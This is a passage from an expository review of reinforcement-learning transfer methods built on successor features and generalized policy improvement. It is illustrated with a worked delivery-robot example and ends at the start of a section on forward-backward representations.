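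Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of weights with solved tasks, so that every new task has one nearby. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.44 this way, the robot would need a solved task within about 0.02 of the new weights. For two prices that each range from 0 to 1, that takes roughly a thousand policies. Yet at any such prices, one of three plans (A, B, or M followed by u) is optimal from s. The theorem supports the intuition that solving a similar task helps, but it can greatly overestimate how large a library has to be.

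### The first experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method about a decade ago in two small simulated environments. One was a flat space with four rooms, where the agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up any of 12 objects on the way by passing over them. The goal always gave a reward of 1. The objects belonged to three classes, and each class had its own reward, drawn at random between −1 and 1. These class rewards changed every 20,000 steps, which began a new task, and the agent went through 250 tasks in a row. The results are averages over 30 runs.

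The successor-feature agent started a new ψ for each task, kept all the old ones and used GPI to act while it learned. One version received four exact features, one for each class of object and one for the goal. Other versions learned their features from data that a Q-learning agent had collected in the first 20 tasks. The comparison agents were plain Q-learning, which started from scratch on every task, and a policy-reuse method. At the start of each attempt, this method picked one earlier policy, favoring those with better recent returns, and mixed that policy's actions with those of the policy it was learning.

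Policy reuse roughly doubled the average return of Q-learning, and every version of the successor-feature agent more than doubled the return of policy reuse. The agents with learned features reached good performance sooner than the agent with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because learned features are active almost everywhere, which gives the agent something to learn from at every step.

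Part of this advantage could have come from the features alone, since the other agents had no comparable description of the rewards. Barreto and colleagues therefore ran their agent with GPI switched off, so that it carried over only its latest ψ. This version outperformed policy reuse at first, but the two eventually reached the same level. With GPI switched on, the agent stayed well ahead of both, which is good evidence that most of the lasting gain came from choosing among stored policies. Irrelevant features and random noise in the features both lowered performance, but gradually. The setting was still favorable, since the agents received a signal when the task changed and could store any number of policies.

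The other environment was a simulated arm with two joints, which had to move its tip to a target. The agents trained on four of the 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each. The reward depended on the distance to the current target. The comparison agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, which received the target's coordinates as an extra input.

On each training target, the successor-feature agent quickly performed almost as well as a network trained on that target alone. Its performance on the other targets, including the eight it never trained on, improved at the same time. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so although the agent never tried to reach the eight test targets during training, it learned throughout to predict how far it would be from them. The experiment therefore tests new combinations of behavior more than new kinds of reward.

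### Three-dimensional rooms and rewards outside the features

The distance bound assumes that φ·w reproduces the new reward exactly. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, remove that assumption. Let r be any reward function and r̂ a reward that the features can represent, such as the best fit to r. If the agent runs GPI for r̂, its loss on r is at most

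2/(1 − γ) × ( ‖r − r̂‖ + min_j ‖r̂ − r_j‖ + ε )

where r_j is the reward of the j-th solved task and ‖·‖ is now the largest difference on any step. The new term is the error of the fit, and it disappears when the features can represent r.

Such an error can make the delivery robot choose the wrong load. Suppose its owner wants single-good loads and sets the reward at 1 for A or B, 0.9 for x or y, and 0 for the mixed load u. As before, regression on A, B and u gives weights of about (0.44, 0.44). From the start state, GPI still takes A or B and gets 1, which is optimal. In the depot, however, the fitted reward is 0.70 for u and 0.39 for x, so the robot takes the mixed load and gets 0 instead of 0.9. The bound is about 25. It is valid for rewards outside the span of the features, but it is again far too loose for the owner to predict the mistake in the depot.

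The 2018 paper also proposes using the rewards of several training tasks as the features. With enough independent tasks, these features can represent every reward that the original features could. For example, if one task rewards food plus tools and another rewards food minus tools, half the sum of the two rewards is a reward for food alone. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary action-value function, which gives the value of one stored policy on one training task. The agent can learn it from the rewards it receives, so φ no longer has to be learned first and cannot collapse to a constant. Barreto and colleagues had found it unstable to learn general features and their successor features at the same time.

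They tested the proposal in a three-dimensional room that the agent saw only as first-person images of 84 × 84 pixels. The room held five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent collected an object by running into it, and another of the same type then appeared elsewhere. Each episode lasted one minute. In each of the four training tasks, one type of object gave a reward of 1 and the others gave none. The nine test tasks used new combinations of rewards, some all positive, some all negative and some mixed, such as 1 for televisions and −1 for balls.

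One version of the agent kept its four stored policies and learned only the weights w on each test task. It reached good performance almost at once, relative to a training scale of hundreds of millions of steps. Agents that learned by a form of Q-learning needed many millions of steps, though on some tasks they eventually caught up with or overtook it. The agent also did well on tasks with negative rewards, although it had seen only positive ones in training. By the standard of Touati and colleagues, this is few-shot rather than zero-shot transfer, because the agent had to infer w from rewards it collected during the test task.

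Another version of the agent also learned a new policy for the test task and added it to the set that GPI compared. It beat the other agents on almost all tasks, with ten runs per task. When all rewards were positive, the new policy made hardly any difference, and GPI kept alternating among the four old ones. When some rewards were negative, GPI chose the new policy more and more often, and performance rose above that of the version with four policies. Training had given the old policies no reason to avoid anything, which limited how well a combination of them could perform.

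To test rewards outside the span of the features, Barreto and colleagues replaced the training tasks with a set that could only represent equal rewards for hats and balloons. They then tested the agent on tasks where these rewards differed. Performance dropped on some tasks, but the effect was generally small.

Barreto and colleagues also describe a case in which GPI fails even though the features are perfect. If each training task gives a reward of −1 for one type of object instead of 1, the rewards still span the same space, and regression can find the right weights for any test task. But standing still is optimal in every one of these training tasks, so the library may hold four policies that do nothing. GPI over them is of little help in a test task where the rewards for objects are positive. They leave open how to choose training tasks so that the policies, as well as the rewards, form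 a good basis.

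## Choosing and combining stored policies

An agent cannot train a policy for every set of reward weights, because there are infinitely many. It does not need to, since one policy is often optimal for a whole range of weights. For the delivery robot, three plans are enough for all non-negative prices. The difficulty is finding such a set of policies.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

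If the delivery robot always starts in s, each plan can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the discounted kilograms of food and tools it delivers. Plan A is at (1, 0) and plan B is at (0, 1). Going to the depot and then choosing x, y or u gives (0.81, 0), (0, 0.81) or (0.72, 0.72), respectively.

A set of reward weights is a direction in the same picture. The value ψ·w measures how far a point lies in the direction of w, so the best policy for w is the one whose point lies farthest in that direction. Multiplying all prices by the same positive number does not change which plan is best, so we can assume they add up to 1. If food has price p, A is worth p, B is worth 1 − p and the mixed load is always worth 0.72. A is best when p is above 0.72, B when p is below 0.28, and the mixed load in between. The two plans that fetch a single good from the depot are never best at any of these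 prices.

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every weight vector under consideration. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy*, take the term from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several rewards and a user decides how much each one counts. They show that the successor-feature problem is the same as the multi-objective one if each feature is treated as one reward.

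The set can leave out policies that look like sensible compromises. Suppose the robot had a sixth plan that delivered 0.9 kg of food and 0.2 kg of tools. No other plan would deliver as much of both goods, since A delivers no tools and the mixed load contains less food. But at p = 0.72 the sixth plan would be worth 0.70, against 0.72 for both of its neighbors, and at any other p the gap to one of them would be larger.

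A robot that flips a coin between A and B delivers (0.5, 0.5) on average, which lies on the straight line between their points. Random choices fill in the region between the plans, and the farthest point of that region in any direction is a corner, possibly tied with other points. In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) compute the whole region for each state of a small grid world. From one state, the region has five corners, and each corner corresponds to a policy that is optimal there for some reward. The number of corners is finite when there are finitely many states and actions, because only finitely many policies pick one definite action per state. The exact computation needs an accurate world model, and Brantley and colleagues do not expect it to scale to large environments.

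### Optimistic linear support

Alegre and colleagues search for the corners by choosing which tasks to train on. They adapt an existing algorithm, optimistic linear support, to successor features:

1. Start a queue with the weight vectors that reward a single feature.
2. Take the vector with the highest priority, train a policy for it, and compute the policy's ψ, averaged over the starting states.
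3. If this ψ is new, store the policy. Delete the queued vectors at which it beats the old library, and add the new corner weights, which are the vectors where the best stored policy changes from one to another.
4. Give each corner weight a priority equal to an upper bound on the optimal value there minus the best value in the library.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The upper bound comes from the tasks the agent has already solved, since no policy can earn more on those than their optimal values. After the robot has solved food alone and tools alone, for example, it knows that no plan delivers more than 1 discounted kilogram of either good. At equal prices of 0.5, a plan could therefore be worth at most 1, while A and B are worth 0.5, so the priority is 0.5. The full run is:

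| Prices (food, tools) | Priority | Policy found | ψ from s | New corner weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | highest | A | (1, 0) | none |
| (0, 1) | highest | B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | M, then u | (0.72, 0.72) | (0.72, 0.28), (0.28, 0.72) |
| (0.72, 0.28) | 0.12 | nothing new | – | none |
| (0.28, 0.72) | 0.12 | nothing new | – | none |

The robot trains five times and ends up with the three plans it needs, far fewer than the distance bound suggested.

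The algorithm only needs to check corner weights because the library's largest shortfall from the optimal value always occurs at one of them. Between two neighboring corners, the same stored policy stays best, so the library's value is linear in the weights. The optimal value is a maximum of many linear functions, so it is convex. The optimal value minus the library's value is therefore also convex, so it is largest at one of the two corners.

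If every training run finds an optimal policy, the algorithm stops after finitely many runs with a complete convex coverage set. Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI over this library then earns the optimal return, averaged over the starting states, for every weight vector w whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. GPI contributes little to this guarantee, because the library already contains an optimal policy for each such w, and an agent that picked the best stored policy at the start and followed it would do equally well. If the training runs only get within ε of the optimum, the best stored policy is also within ε. The same holds if training stops early, once no priority exceeds ε.

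The restriction on the weights excludes rewards with penalties. Alegre and colleagues consider it harmless because rescaling a reward does not change its optimal policy, but rescaling by a positive number can't make a negative weight positive. If the robot loses 1 for every kilogram of either good, its best plan is to fetch a single good from the depot, which loses 0.81, and neither of the plans that do this is in the set of three. A designer can include penalties by adding a negative copy of a feature. However, the number of corner weights generally grows exponentially with the number of features, so each added feature can require much more computation. With one feature per state, the algorithm would in principle find an optimal policy for every reward that depends only on the state, but the computation would rarely be practical.

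In experiments by Alegre and colleagues, GPI made a large difference before the library was complete. They used a standard test in which a submarine collects one of ten treasures and is penalized for each step. A complete library has ten policies, one per treasure. Picking the best stored policy took 13 rounds of training to become optimal for all weights, while GPI took three. This result depended on the environment, since for the delivery robot, GPI over A and B never finds the mixed load.

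On a simulated two-jointed arm with four targets, optimistic linear support solved the problem in five rounds, while the competing methods had not solved it after fifteen. The arm then faced a new random weighting of the targets every 10,000 steps. GPI over the policies from optimistic linear support always performed at least as well as GPI over the other methods' policies, and better than a deep Q-network that had to relearn for each new weighting.

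### Two other ways to choose a library

*Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a set of stored policies by the reward on which it does worst. The algorithm first trains a policy for random reward weights. It then repeatedly finds the weights of length at most 1 for which the best stored policy earns least, and trains a new policy for those weights. Finding the worst weights is a convex optimization problem and takes little computation compared with training. The worst-case value rises strictly in every round, and when the algorithm stops, no single additional policy could raise it.

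The weakness of this criterion is that the agent's behavior may not matter on the worst reward. Suppose exactly one of d features equals 1 at every step, and scale ψ so that its entries add up to 1. If every weight is −1/√d, every policy earns exactly −1/√d, so no library can have a better worst case. A library with the best possible worst case can also do worse than necessary on other rewards. In the delivery robot example, the mixed load always earns 0.72 when prices are non-negative and add up to 1. No plan earns more at equal prices, so a library containing only the mixed load already has the best possible worst case. But if only food pays, the robot gets 0.72, while A would earn 1.

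The criterion produced more useful libraries in experiments than this example suggests. Zahavy and colleagues tested it in a 10 × 10 grid with several classes of items, using 500 random rewards and averaging over ten runs. Their algorithm needed two policies to reach an average value of 0.07, while training on random rewards or on one feature at a time took four. To reach 0.1, their algorithm needed four policies, while the alternatives needed seven and nine. It also produced varied ways of moving and holding a pose on six simulated bodies, without the usual task rewards.

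In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) use only one policy per feature. They train each policy with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on all others, so it learns to collect one type of item and avoid the rest. They prove that GPI over these policies earns the highest possible total reward for every w. The proof requires that actions have no random effects, that the agent can obtain each feature without triggering the others, and that later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Under the last condition, a policy that takes 40 steps to collect an item is as good as one that takes four.

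The delivery robot does not meet these conditions, and for it the method only produces A and B again.

Alver and Precup tested the method in a 10 × 10 grid with two types of items and 17 weightings, none of which penalized both types. Two policies that each collected one type and avoided the other did well on all 17 weightings. Two policies that each collected one type and ignored the other, as in much of the earlier work, failed when one type carried a penalty. The same weakness had appeared in the three-dimensional room. Adding as many as three more policies to the better pair did not improve performance. The better pair also kept its advantage when 12.5% or 25% of moves slipped, although the proof does not cover random effects.

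Alver and Precup argue that guaranteeing optimal discounted behavior would generally require a policy for each of infinitely many weightings. This is too pessimistic for finite environments, where the coverage set has finitely many corners and one policy per corner is enough, though there can still be far too many policies to train.

Which method performs best in the published comparisons depends on the test. In Alver and Precup's grid, the worst-case method produced different libraries depending on its random first reward, and it did not reliably cover all tasks. In a four-room grid with discounting, Alegre and colleagues found that the worst-case method led for the first five rounds and then stopped improving. The one-policy-per-feature method did poorly, which they attributed to its design for undiscounted rewards. Optimistic linear support has the broadest guarantee of the three, so it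 is the safest choice when there are few features and enough time to train. With dozens of features, a designer would have to stop it early or use one of the other two methods, which need less computation.

### Changing the weights over time

In all these methods, the agent receives one w and keeps it for the whole task. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, let a higher-level learner choose a new w repeatedly during the task. The title compares each stored skill to a piano key and a weighted combination of skills to a chord, so keeping w fixed is like holding one chord throughout.

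The skills are options, which are behaviors with a rule for when to stop. Barreto and colleagues add a "stop" action with its own bonus, and a skill ends when this bonus exceeds the value of continuing. The higher-level learner picks w, GPI controls the agent until it selects "stop", and the learner then receives the reward collected so far and picks again. Any ordinary learning method can fill this role, because it can treat each w as an action.

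Changing w during an episode can produce behavior that no single w would produce from the same library. Suppose the delivery robot stores only the policies for food and for tools, and each good gives a reward of 1. If the learner starts with w = (−1, −1), A and B are each worth −1 and going to the depot is worth −0.81, so GPI goes to the depot. There the learner switches to w = (1, 1), and GPI takes the mixed load. The robot earns the optimal return of 1.44, which GPI misses if it uses the true w = (1, 1) throughout. The first w steers the robot but does not describe the task, and the learner has to discover by trial and error that it is useful.

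The method therefore gives up zero-shot transfer, but the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of the features. In one experiment, an agent had to keep two nutrients within set ranges by walking to different foods, while both nutrients steadily ran down. The value of a food depended on how much of each nutrient the agent already had, so no fixed w could describe the task. The learner chose among eight weightings, which made the agent seek, avoid or ignore each nutrient. It did well in two versions of the task, while its two competitors, Q-learning with and without the two basic skills, ranked very differently from one version to the other. With ten nutrients there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of seeking, avoiding and ignoring, but the keyboard would need only ten policies, each with predictions for ten features.

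A simulated four-legged robot learned to run in three directions and then had to reach a target that moved each time it got there. It learned faster using these three skills than controlling its joints directly, and combining the skills brought another large gain. Choosing among eight directions took longer to learn than choosing among four but led to better final performance.

Barreto and colleagues also compared GPI with a rule that evaluates each skill on its own goal and adds up the weighted values. GPI performed better on the four-legged robot. The sum can be too high because it counts rewards as if the agent could follow several policies at once. For the delivery robot at equal prices, the sum for the depot is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. This happens to send the robot to the mixed load, but if the depot had no mixed load, the robot would still go there and earn 0.81 instead of 1.

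In 2020, Barreto and other researchers used the name "generalized policy updates" for evaluating stored policies on a new reward and applying GPI, and they again treated the weights as actions. Alver and Precup used this approach for two tasks that no fixed w can express. In the first, the agent had to collect all items of one type before the other type, and in the second, it had to collect whichever type was more common. The agent learned to choose among five weightings depending on the state. The choice of library still matters when the weights can change. The agent learned faster and performed better in the end with policies that collect one type and avoid the other than with policies that ignore the other type. With the policies that avoid the other type, it also matched the final performance of a deep Q-network.

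Researchers usually designed the basic skills for option keyboards by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* proposes deriving them from the agent's successor representation instead. The resulting skills, called eigenoptions, come from orthogonal vectors, so the keyboard has distinct behaviors to combine.

### Do people reuse policies in this way?

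GPI is also a hypothesis about human behavior. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* contrasts GPI with a more flexible strategy, remembering the structure that earlier solutions share and filling in the details of the new situation. It cites behavioral data showing that people tended to reuse whole solutions from earlier tasks. GPI with successor features predicted how people generalized when the tasks shared an environment.

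In the delivery problem, people's choices can help distinguish planning from GPI. After practicing with food prices and tool prices separately, a planner who sees equal prices goes to the depot, while someone who uses GPI takes A or B. This mistake is more informative than a correct choice that both accounts predict. It would still not show that the person predicts sums of features, because they could remember two good routes and compare them in some other way.

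## Universal successor features and the choice of features

Building a library of policies requires a training run for each policy. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) replaces the library with a single neural network that predicts successor features for a family of policies. The network takes as input the state, the action and a vector z, which identifies a policy by the task it is meant to solve.

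### A policy for every z

The vector z has as many entries as the reward weights, so every z defines a reward φ·z. Universal successor features are the successor features of the policies π_z that are greedy for these rewards:

ψ(s, a, z) = E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ], following π_z after action a

π_z(s) = argmax_a ψ(s, a, z)·z

The definition looks circular, since ψ depends on the policy and the policy depends on ψ. Multiplying the Bellman equation for ψ by z resolves this:

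ψ(s, a, z)·z = E[ φ(s, a, s₁)·z + γ max_{a₁} ψ(s₁, a₁, z)·z ]

This is the equation that Q-learning solves for the reward φ·z, and its only solution is the optimal action-value function. If the definition holds exactly, π_z is therefore optimal for φ·z. For a new reward, the agent finds w by regression, sets z = w and follows π_z.

For the delivery robot, a perfectly trained network would give:

| z (food, tools) | Choice in the depot | ψ(s, M, z) | Value of M | Better of A and B | Choice at the start |
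|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | 1 | A |
| (0, 1) | y | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | 1 | B |
| (1, 0.5) | u | (0.72, 0.72) | 1.08 | 1 | M |
| (1, 1) | u | (0.72, 0.72) | 1.44 | 1 | M |
| (−1, −2) | x | (0.81, 0) | −0.81 | −1 | M |

The third and fourth rows include the trip to the depot that GPI over the food and tool policies missed. The last row shows that the same network can also handle penalties.

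The network can also evaluate the policy for z on a task with different weights w, because the policy's value on that task is ψ(s, a, z)·w. For example, if only food is rewarded, the trip for the mixed load has value (0.72, 0.72)·(1, 0) = 0.72.

Some policies do not correspond to any z. Borsa and colleagues note that any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that penalizes all other actions. But that reward may not be a weighted sum of the features. For example, only z = (0, 0) makes it optimal for the robot to choose A at the start and y in the depot, so the family leaves this policy out.

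### The training loop

Borsa and colleagues train the network as follows:

1. Pick a training task with weights w, act for it with some random exploration, and record each step's state, action, features and next state.
2. Draw several vectors z, for example from a normal distribution centered on w.
3. For each z, find the action a′ in the next state s′ with the highest ψ(s′, a′, z)·z.
4. Move ψ(s, a, z) toward φ + γ ψ(s′, a′, z), with the same z on both sides.

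The weights w do not appear in the last step. They only influence which experience the agent collects, while z determines which policy it learns about. If the robot goes to the depot once and its estimates for the depot are already correct, that single transition supplies the target for ψ(s, M, z) in every row of the table, including rows for policies it has never followed.

In the larger of the two experiments, the agent drew 30 vectors z at a time. This added little computation, because the network processed the camera image once and used z only in its last layers.

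Touati and colleagues simplify the fourth step. Since π_z depends only on the number ψ(s, a, z)·z, they correct that number instead of the whole vector, and report better performance. But this leaves ψ(s, a, z)·w untrained for other weights w, and GPI needs those values to compare policies on a new task.

### Adding GPI

An agent with universal successor features can apply GPI to any set C of vectors z:

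π(s) = argmax_a max_{z in C} ψ(s, a, z)·w

If C contains only w, the agent follows the network's policy for the new task, and if C contains the training tasks, it uses GPI as in the earlier sections. The bound on the agent's loss has one term for the distance between w and the nearest vector in C, and another for the largest error in ψ among the vectors in C. Including w removes the first term but can increase the second if the network had little training near w.

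Borsa and colleagues first tested this on a problem much like the delivery robot's. A traveler can go straight to the best café, with features (1, 0), or the best restaurant, with features (0, 1). She can also explore the city first, which loses her 0.05 of each feature but adds five places that serve both to her options. The two training tasks rewarded only coffee or only food, and the 50 test tasks rewarded mixtures of the two. GPI with exact successor features for the two training policies was suboptimal on most test tasks, because neither policy uses the mixed places. The universal network, trained on five random vectors z at a time, soon came close to optimal. A network that learned values directly from the two training tasks did worse than the universal network.

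The second experiment reused the three-dimensional room with four types of objects and its four training tasks. After training, Borsa and colleagues froze the network and gave it new task weights w. It did well even on tasks with negative rewards, which were absent from training. It also clearly outperformed two networks that took w as an input without using the form φ·w.

However, GPI over the four training tasks did better here than the policy for the new task alone, and adding w to that set sometimes lowered performance, especially when some rewards were negative. Borsa and colleagues think errors in ψ at w are a likely cause. When they raised the variance of z around the training tasks from 0.1 to 0.5, the policy for the new task almost matched GPI, though this comparison averages only three runs. The network could apparently produce good policies it had never run, but only where training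 had covered similar values of z, and GPI over the training tasks was safer elsewhere.

### Learning values directly from the reward

Nikulski and colleagues point out that with z = w, universal successor features solve the same problem as a universal value function, one of the direct representations from the first section. The two differ in how much the network has to learn from examples.

A one-state problem from Borsa and colleagues shows the advantage of interpolating successor features rather than values. The agent can wait, which earns nothing, or accept a payment w, which ends the run. Suppose γ = 0.9, and two networks train on w = −1 and w = 1 and interpolate linearly between them. One predicts values directly, and the other, the universal network, predicts successor features and multiplies them by w. The optimal value of waiting is 0 at w = −1 and 0.9 at w = 1, where the agent can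 accept the payment one step later. At w = 0.2, the direct network therefore assigns 0.54 to waiting and 0.2 to accepting, so the agent waits forever. The universal network predicts 0.54 discounted payments after waiting and 1 after accepting. Multiplied by 0.2, these are worth 0.108 and 0.2, so the agent accepts, which is optimal. Both networks make the same interpolation error, but the universal network does not have to learn the multiplication by w.

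Direct networks do not require rewards to be weighted sums of features. Di Ventura and colleagues describe functional reward encoding, in which one network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a vector, and a second network learns the best behavior for each vector. The training rewards include goals, linear functions and the outputs of random networks. Compression limits this method too, because two rewards with the same vector get the same policy.

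### The instant-extraction test

Universal successor features pass the instant-extraction test, as direct networks do, because a single input vector selects the policy. GPI over a library fails it because each stored policy adds computation. GPI over five vectors z is an intermediate case because its computation grows with the number of vectors compared but not with the number of policies the network can produce.

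The test measures only the computation needed to extract a policy, so an agent that takes one greedy step on a single stored policy also passes, even though its behavior isn't guaranteed to be optimal. Di Ventura and colleagues argue that a method can extract policies instantly and guarantee that they are optimal only if it indexes its policies by the rewards they are optimal for. Such a method must sample artificial rewards during training, as the loop above does with the vectors z, which moves some of the computation from the time of use to training.

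They also measured the errors of both approaches in a four-room grid with 104 cells. The library of policies lost value mainly because it did not contain the right policy for each task, especially with many features. The universal network had no such loss, but it predicted successor features less accurately. The total errors were similar, so passing the test did not make the agent better overall.

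### What the features leave out

Universal successor features remove the need to choose a library of policies, but someone still has to choose the features φ. The optimality guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of these features, and training ψ further cannot extend it to other rewards.

Features that describe a state well can still be poor for expressing rewards. In a maze, for example, the coordinates (x, y) identify every position. But a reward that is a weighted sum of x and y increases toward some edge, so no choice of weights makes a spot in the middle the best place. Touati and colleagues think this is why features trained to reconstruct or predict the state failed on their maze tasks.

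They also give an example where two features are enough for any goal. Twelve rooms form a ring, numbered like the hours on a clock, and the features of room s are the cosine and sine of its angle. If w equals the features of room 3, the reward φ·w is 1 in room 3, 0.87 in rooms 2 and 4, and −1 in room 9. The best policy is then to take the shorter way to room 3.

If the owner's actual reward is 1 in room 3 and 0 elsewhere, regression gives the same w multiplied by 1/6. The fitted reward is only 0.17 in room 3 and 0.14 next door, so it matches the actual reward poorly, but it leads to the same behavior. The features fail if the owner rewards rooms 3 and 9 equally. The two rooms' descriptions cancel out, so regression gives w = (0, 0) and the agent has no reason to prefer any room.

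### Learning the features

Early proposals used features that distinguish behaviors. The best known is VISR, from *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019). Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, summarizes its training as a loop in which the agent draws a vector z, trains π_z on the reward φ·z, runs the policy, and then changes φ to increase φ·z in the states it visited. Suppose π_z visits the kitchen more than other policies do. The update turns φ(kitchen) toward z, which raises the reward for being in the kitchen under z, so π_z goes there even more often. Over time, different vectors z come to correspond to different places.

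VISR maximizes the mutual information between z and the visited states, which measures how well an observer could guess z from the states. Its successor APS estimates this mutual information from distances between neighboring data points, whereas VISR uses a learned lower bound. Both methods rely on the assumption that features that separate the agent's own behaviors will also express later tasks. According to Touati and colleagues, other researchers dispute whether some of these methods trained without rewards, because training included a signal at the end of each run that was closely related to the test tasks in some common environments. Results dropped sharply without this signal.

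Laplacian features depend on which states follow one another in the data. Their loss has two parts:

L(φ) = E‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖² + λ × (penalty unless the features are uncorrelated and equally large)

The first part makes features change slowly along the recorded paths, and the second keeps them from all becoming the same. The solutions are eigenfunctions of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states are neighbors. On the ring, the slowest-changing eigenfunctions, apart from a constant, are the sine and cosine. This approach assumes that useful rewards also change gradually along these paths. The recorded behavior determines which states count as neighbors, so different data can produce different features.

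HILP, short for Hilbert representations, measures closeness by travel time. It places each state at a point φ(s) so that the distance between two points approximates the number of steps between the states. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall can therefore end up far apart. The training rewards pay for movement in a direction z:

r_z(s, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

Without discounting, the rewards along a path add up to (φ(end) − φ(start))·z, the net distance moved in the direction z. For a new reward function, regression finds the z whose movement rewards fit it best.

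Euclidean distances cannot reproduce all travel times. For example, if four rooms a, b, c and d form a loop, a and c are two steps apart, and b and d are each one step from both. The only point at distance 1 from both a and c is the midpoint between them, so b and d would have to share it, although they are two steps apart. Euclidean distances also cannot represent one-way routes, because they are the same in both directions. HILP therefore assumes that approximate travel times are accurate enough to guide the agent.

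In the methods above except VISR and APS, the loss for φ does not depend on whether a network can predict the resulting ψ accurately. Di Ventura and colleagues warn that errors from the two stages can add up. TD-JEPA (2025) trains both together. A predictor T takes φ(s), an action and z, and minimizes

‖ T(φ(s), a, z) − φ̄(s′) − γ T̄(φ̄(s′), a′, z) ‖²

The bars mark slowly updated copies, and a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′. This is the Bellman loss for successor features with T in place of ψ, but it also trains φ through the input to T. The loss favors features whose long-run sums the network can predict from the features themselves. It does not ensure that these features also express the owner's rewards.

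*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* proposes a simpler method, RLDP. A network predicts the features of the next several states (five in the main experiments) from the features of one state and the actions that followed. The agent then freezes φ and trains ψ on top of it. Learning φ this way needs no policy, so it never relies on guesses about actions missing from the data. The method assumes that features sufficient for predicting the next few steps are also useful for rewards. Prediction alone made the features of different states increasingly similar, a mild form of the collapse described earlier. Adding even a small penalty on this similarity, with a weight of 0.01, improved returns by a statistically significant amount.

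The RLDP paper also proves a bound on the return lost through prediction errors. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, so it does not establish whether RLDP learns features that satisfy this assumption. The bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

### Deriving features from expected performance

Ollivier starts from the quantity that researchers measure when they test a zero-shot agent, its average return over many rewards. The real distribution of future rewards is unknown, so he assumes a prior β and minimizes

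ℓ = −E_{r from β} E_{s₀}[ return of π_{z(r)} from s₀ under r ]

where z(r) is the vector that the agent computes from reward r. The main prior is white noise, in which the reward in each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. A high reward in one room then carries no information about the room next door.

A short vector z cannot distinguish all reward functions, so many of them share one policy π_z. The return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average return over those reward functions equals its return under their average. The best π_z is therefore the optimal policy for the average of all reward functions that lead to z. For example, suppose two equally likely reward functions lead to the same z, one giving a reward of 1 in the kitchen and the other a reward of 3 in the workshop. The average reward is 0.5 in the kitchen and 1.5 in the workshop,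 so a robot that starts in the hall should always go to the workshop.

Ollivier then shows that if z comes from regression on φ and rewards are white noise, the average reward for z is φ·z. Universal successor features already train their policies on this reward, so for fixed features the standard method is optimal under this prior. The loss becomes

ℓ = −1/(1 − γ) × E_z E_s[ φ(s)·z ]

Here s is a state that π_z visits, with later visits discounted. The vector z comes from a normal distribution with covariance C⁻¹, where C is the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ over the data. An agent can reduce this loss by changing φ, without sampling a complete reward function.

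The resulting training loop is almost the same as VISR's, because both increase φ·z in the states that π_z visits. VISR keeps φ(s) and z at length 1, because it could otherwise lower its loss just by rescaling φ. In Ollivier's version, halving φ doubles the typical size of z, so the product stays the same. VISR was not designed to maximize average performance on new tasks, but apart from this difference in scaling, it does so for white-noise rewards.

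The same result shows that the best features can ignore the rewards in most states. Suppose the agent can quickly reach any state and stay there, γ is close to 1, and φ has only one entry. Ollivier proves that the best feature is then zero everywhere except in two states, where it has opposite signs. In effect, the agent compares the rewards in those two states and goes to the one with the higher reward.

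If the rewards in 100 states are white noise, independent with a standard deviation of 1, this strategy earns about 0.56 per step on average with the narrow feature. A feature that rises evenly from the first state to the last earns only about 0.14, because it averages over many unrelated rewards, and their average is a poor predictor of the reward in any one state.

But if each of the owner's actual tasks is to reach one of the 100 states, the narrow feature gives z = 0 for 98 of the goals. The agent cannot tell these goals apart, and more data or a larger network would not help. A feature with a different value in each state would identify every goal, provided the agent trained a policy for the goal that each z represents. Training on the reward φ·z would not work, because with a single evenly rising feature, the agent maximizes that reward by always going to one end.

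A prior with smoother rewards does not fix this, since the best single feature still picks out two states, though they are farther apart. Ollivier suggests mixing dense rewards with rewards at one or a few goals, which is easy because the loss for a mixture is the weighted average of the separate losses. He considers it unclear how much this would help. Penalizing differences in performance between tasks is another option.

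His derivation also assumes that the agent knows the reward exactly once the task begins. If the average reward for z has a reachable maximum, an agent following π_z goes straight there and stays, without checking whether the actual reward is higher elsewhere. For uncertain rewards, he recommends methods that keep learning during the task.

With Ollivier's result, a designer chooses a prior over rewards instead of choosing features, which may be just as hard. Forward-backward representations don't require the designer to choose either in advance, because they learn their features by approximating which states many different policies will reach.

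## Forward-backward representations

Dayan's table of visits works for every reward, but it has one column per state and holds for only one policy. Successor features shorten the table, but someone has to choose the features first. A forward-backward (FB) representation learns a short description of the table during training and approximates the table for a whole family of policies at once. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the method.

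### The successor measure

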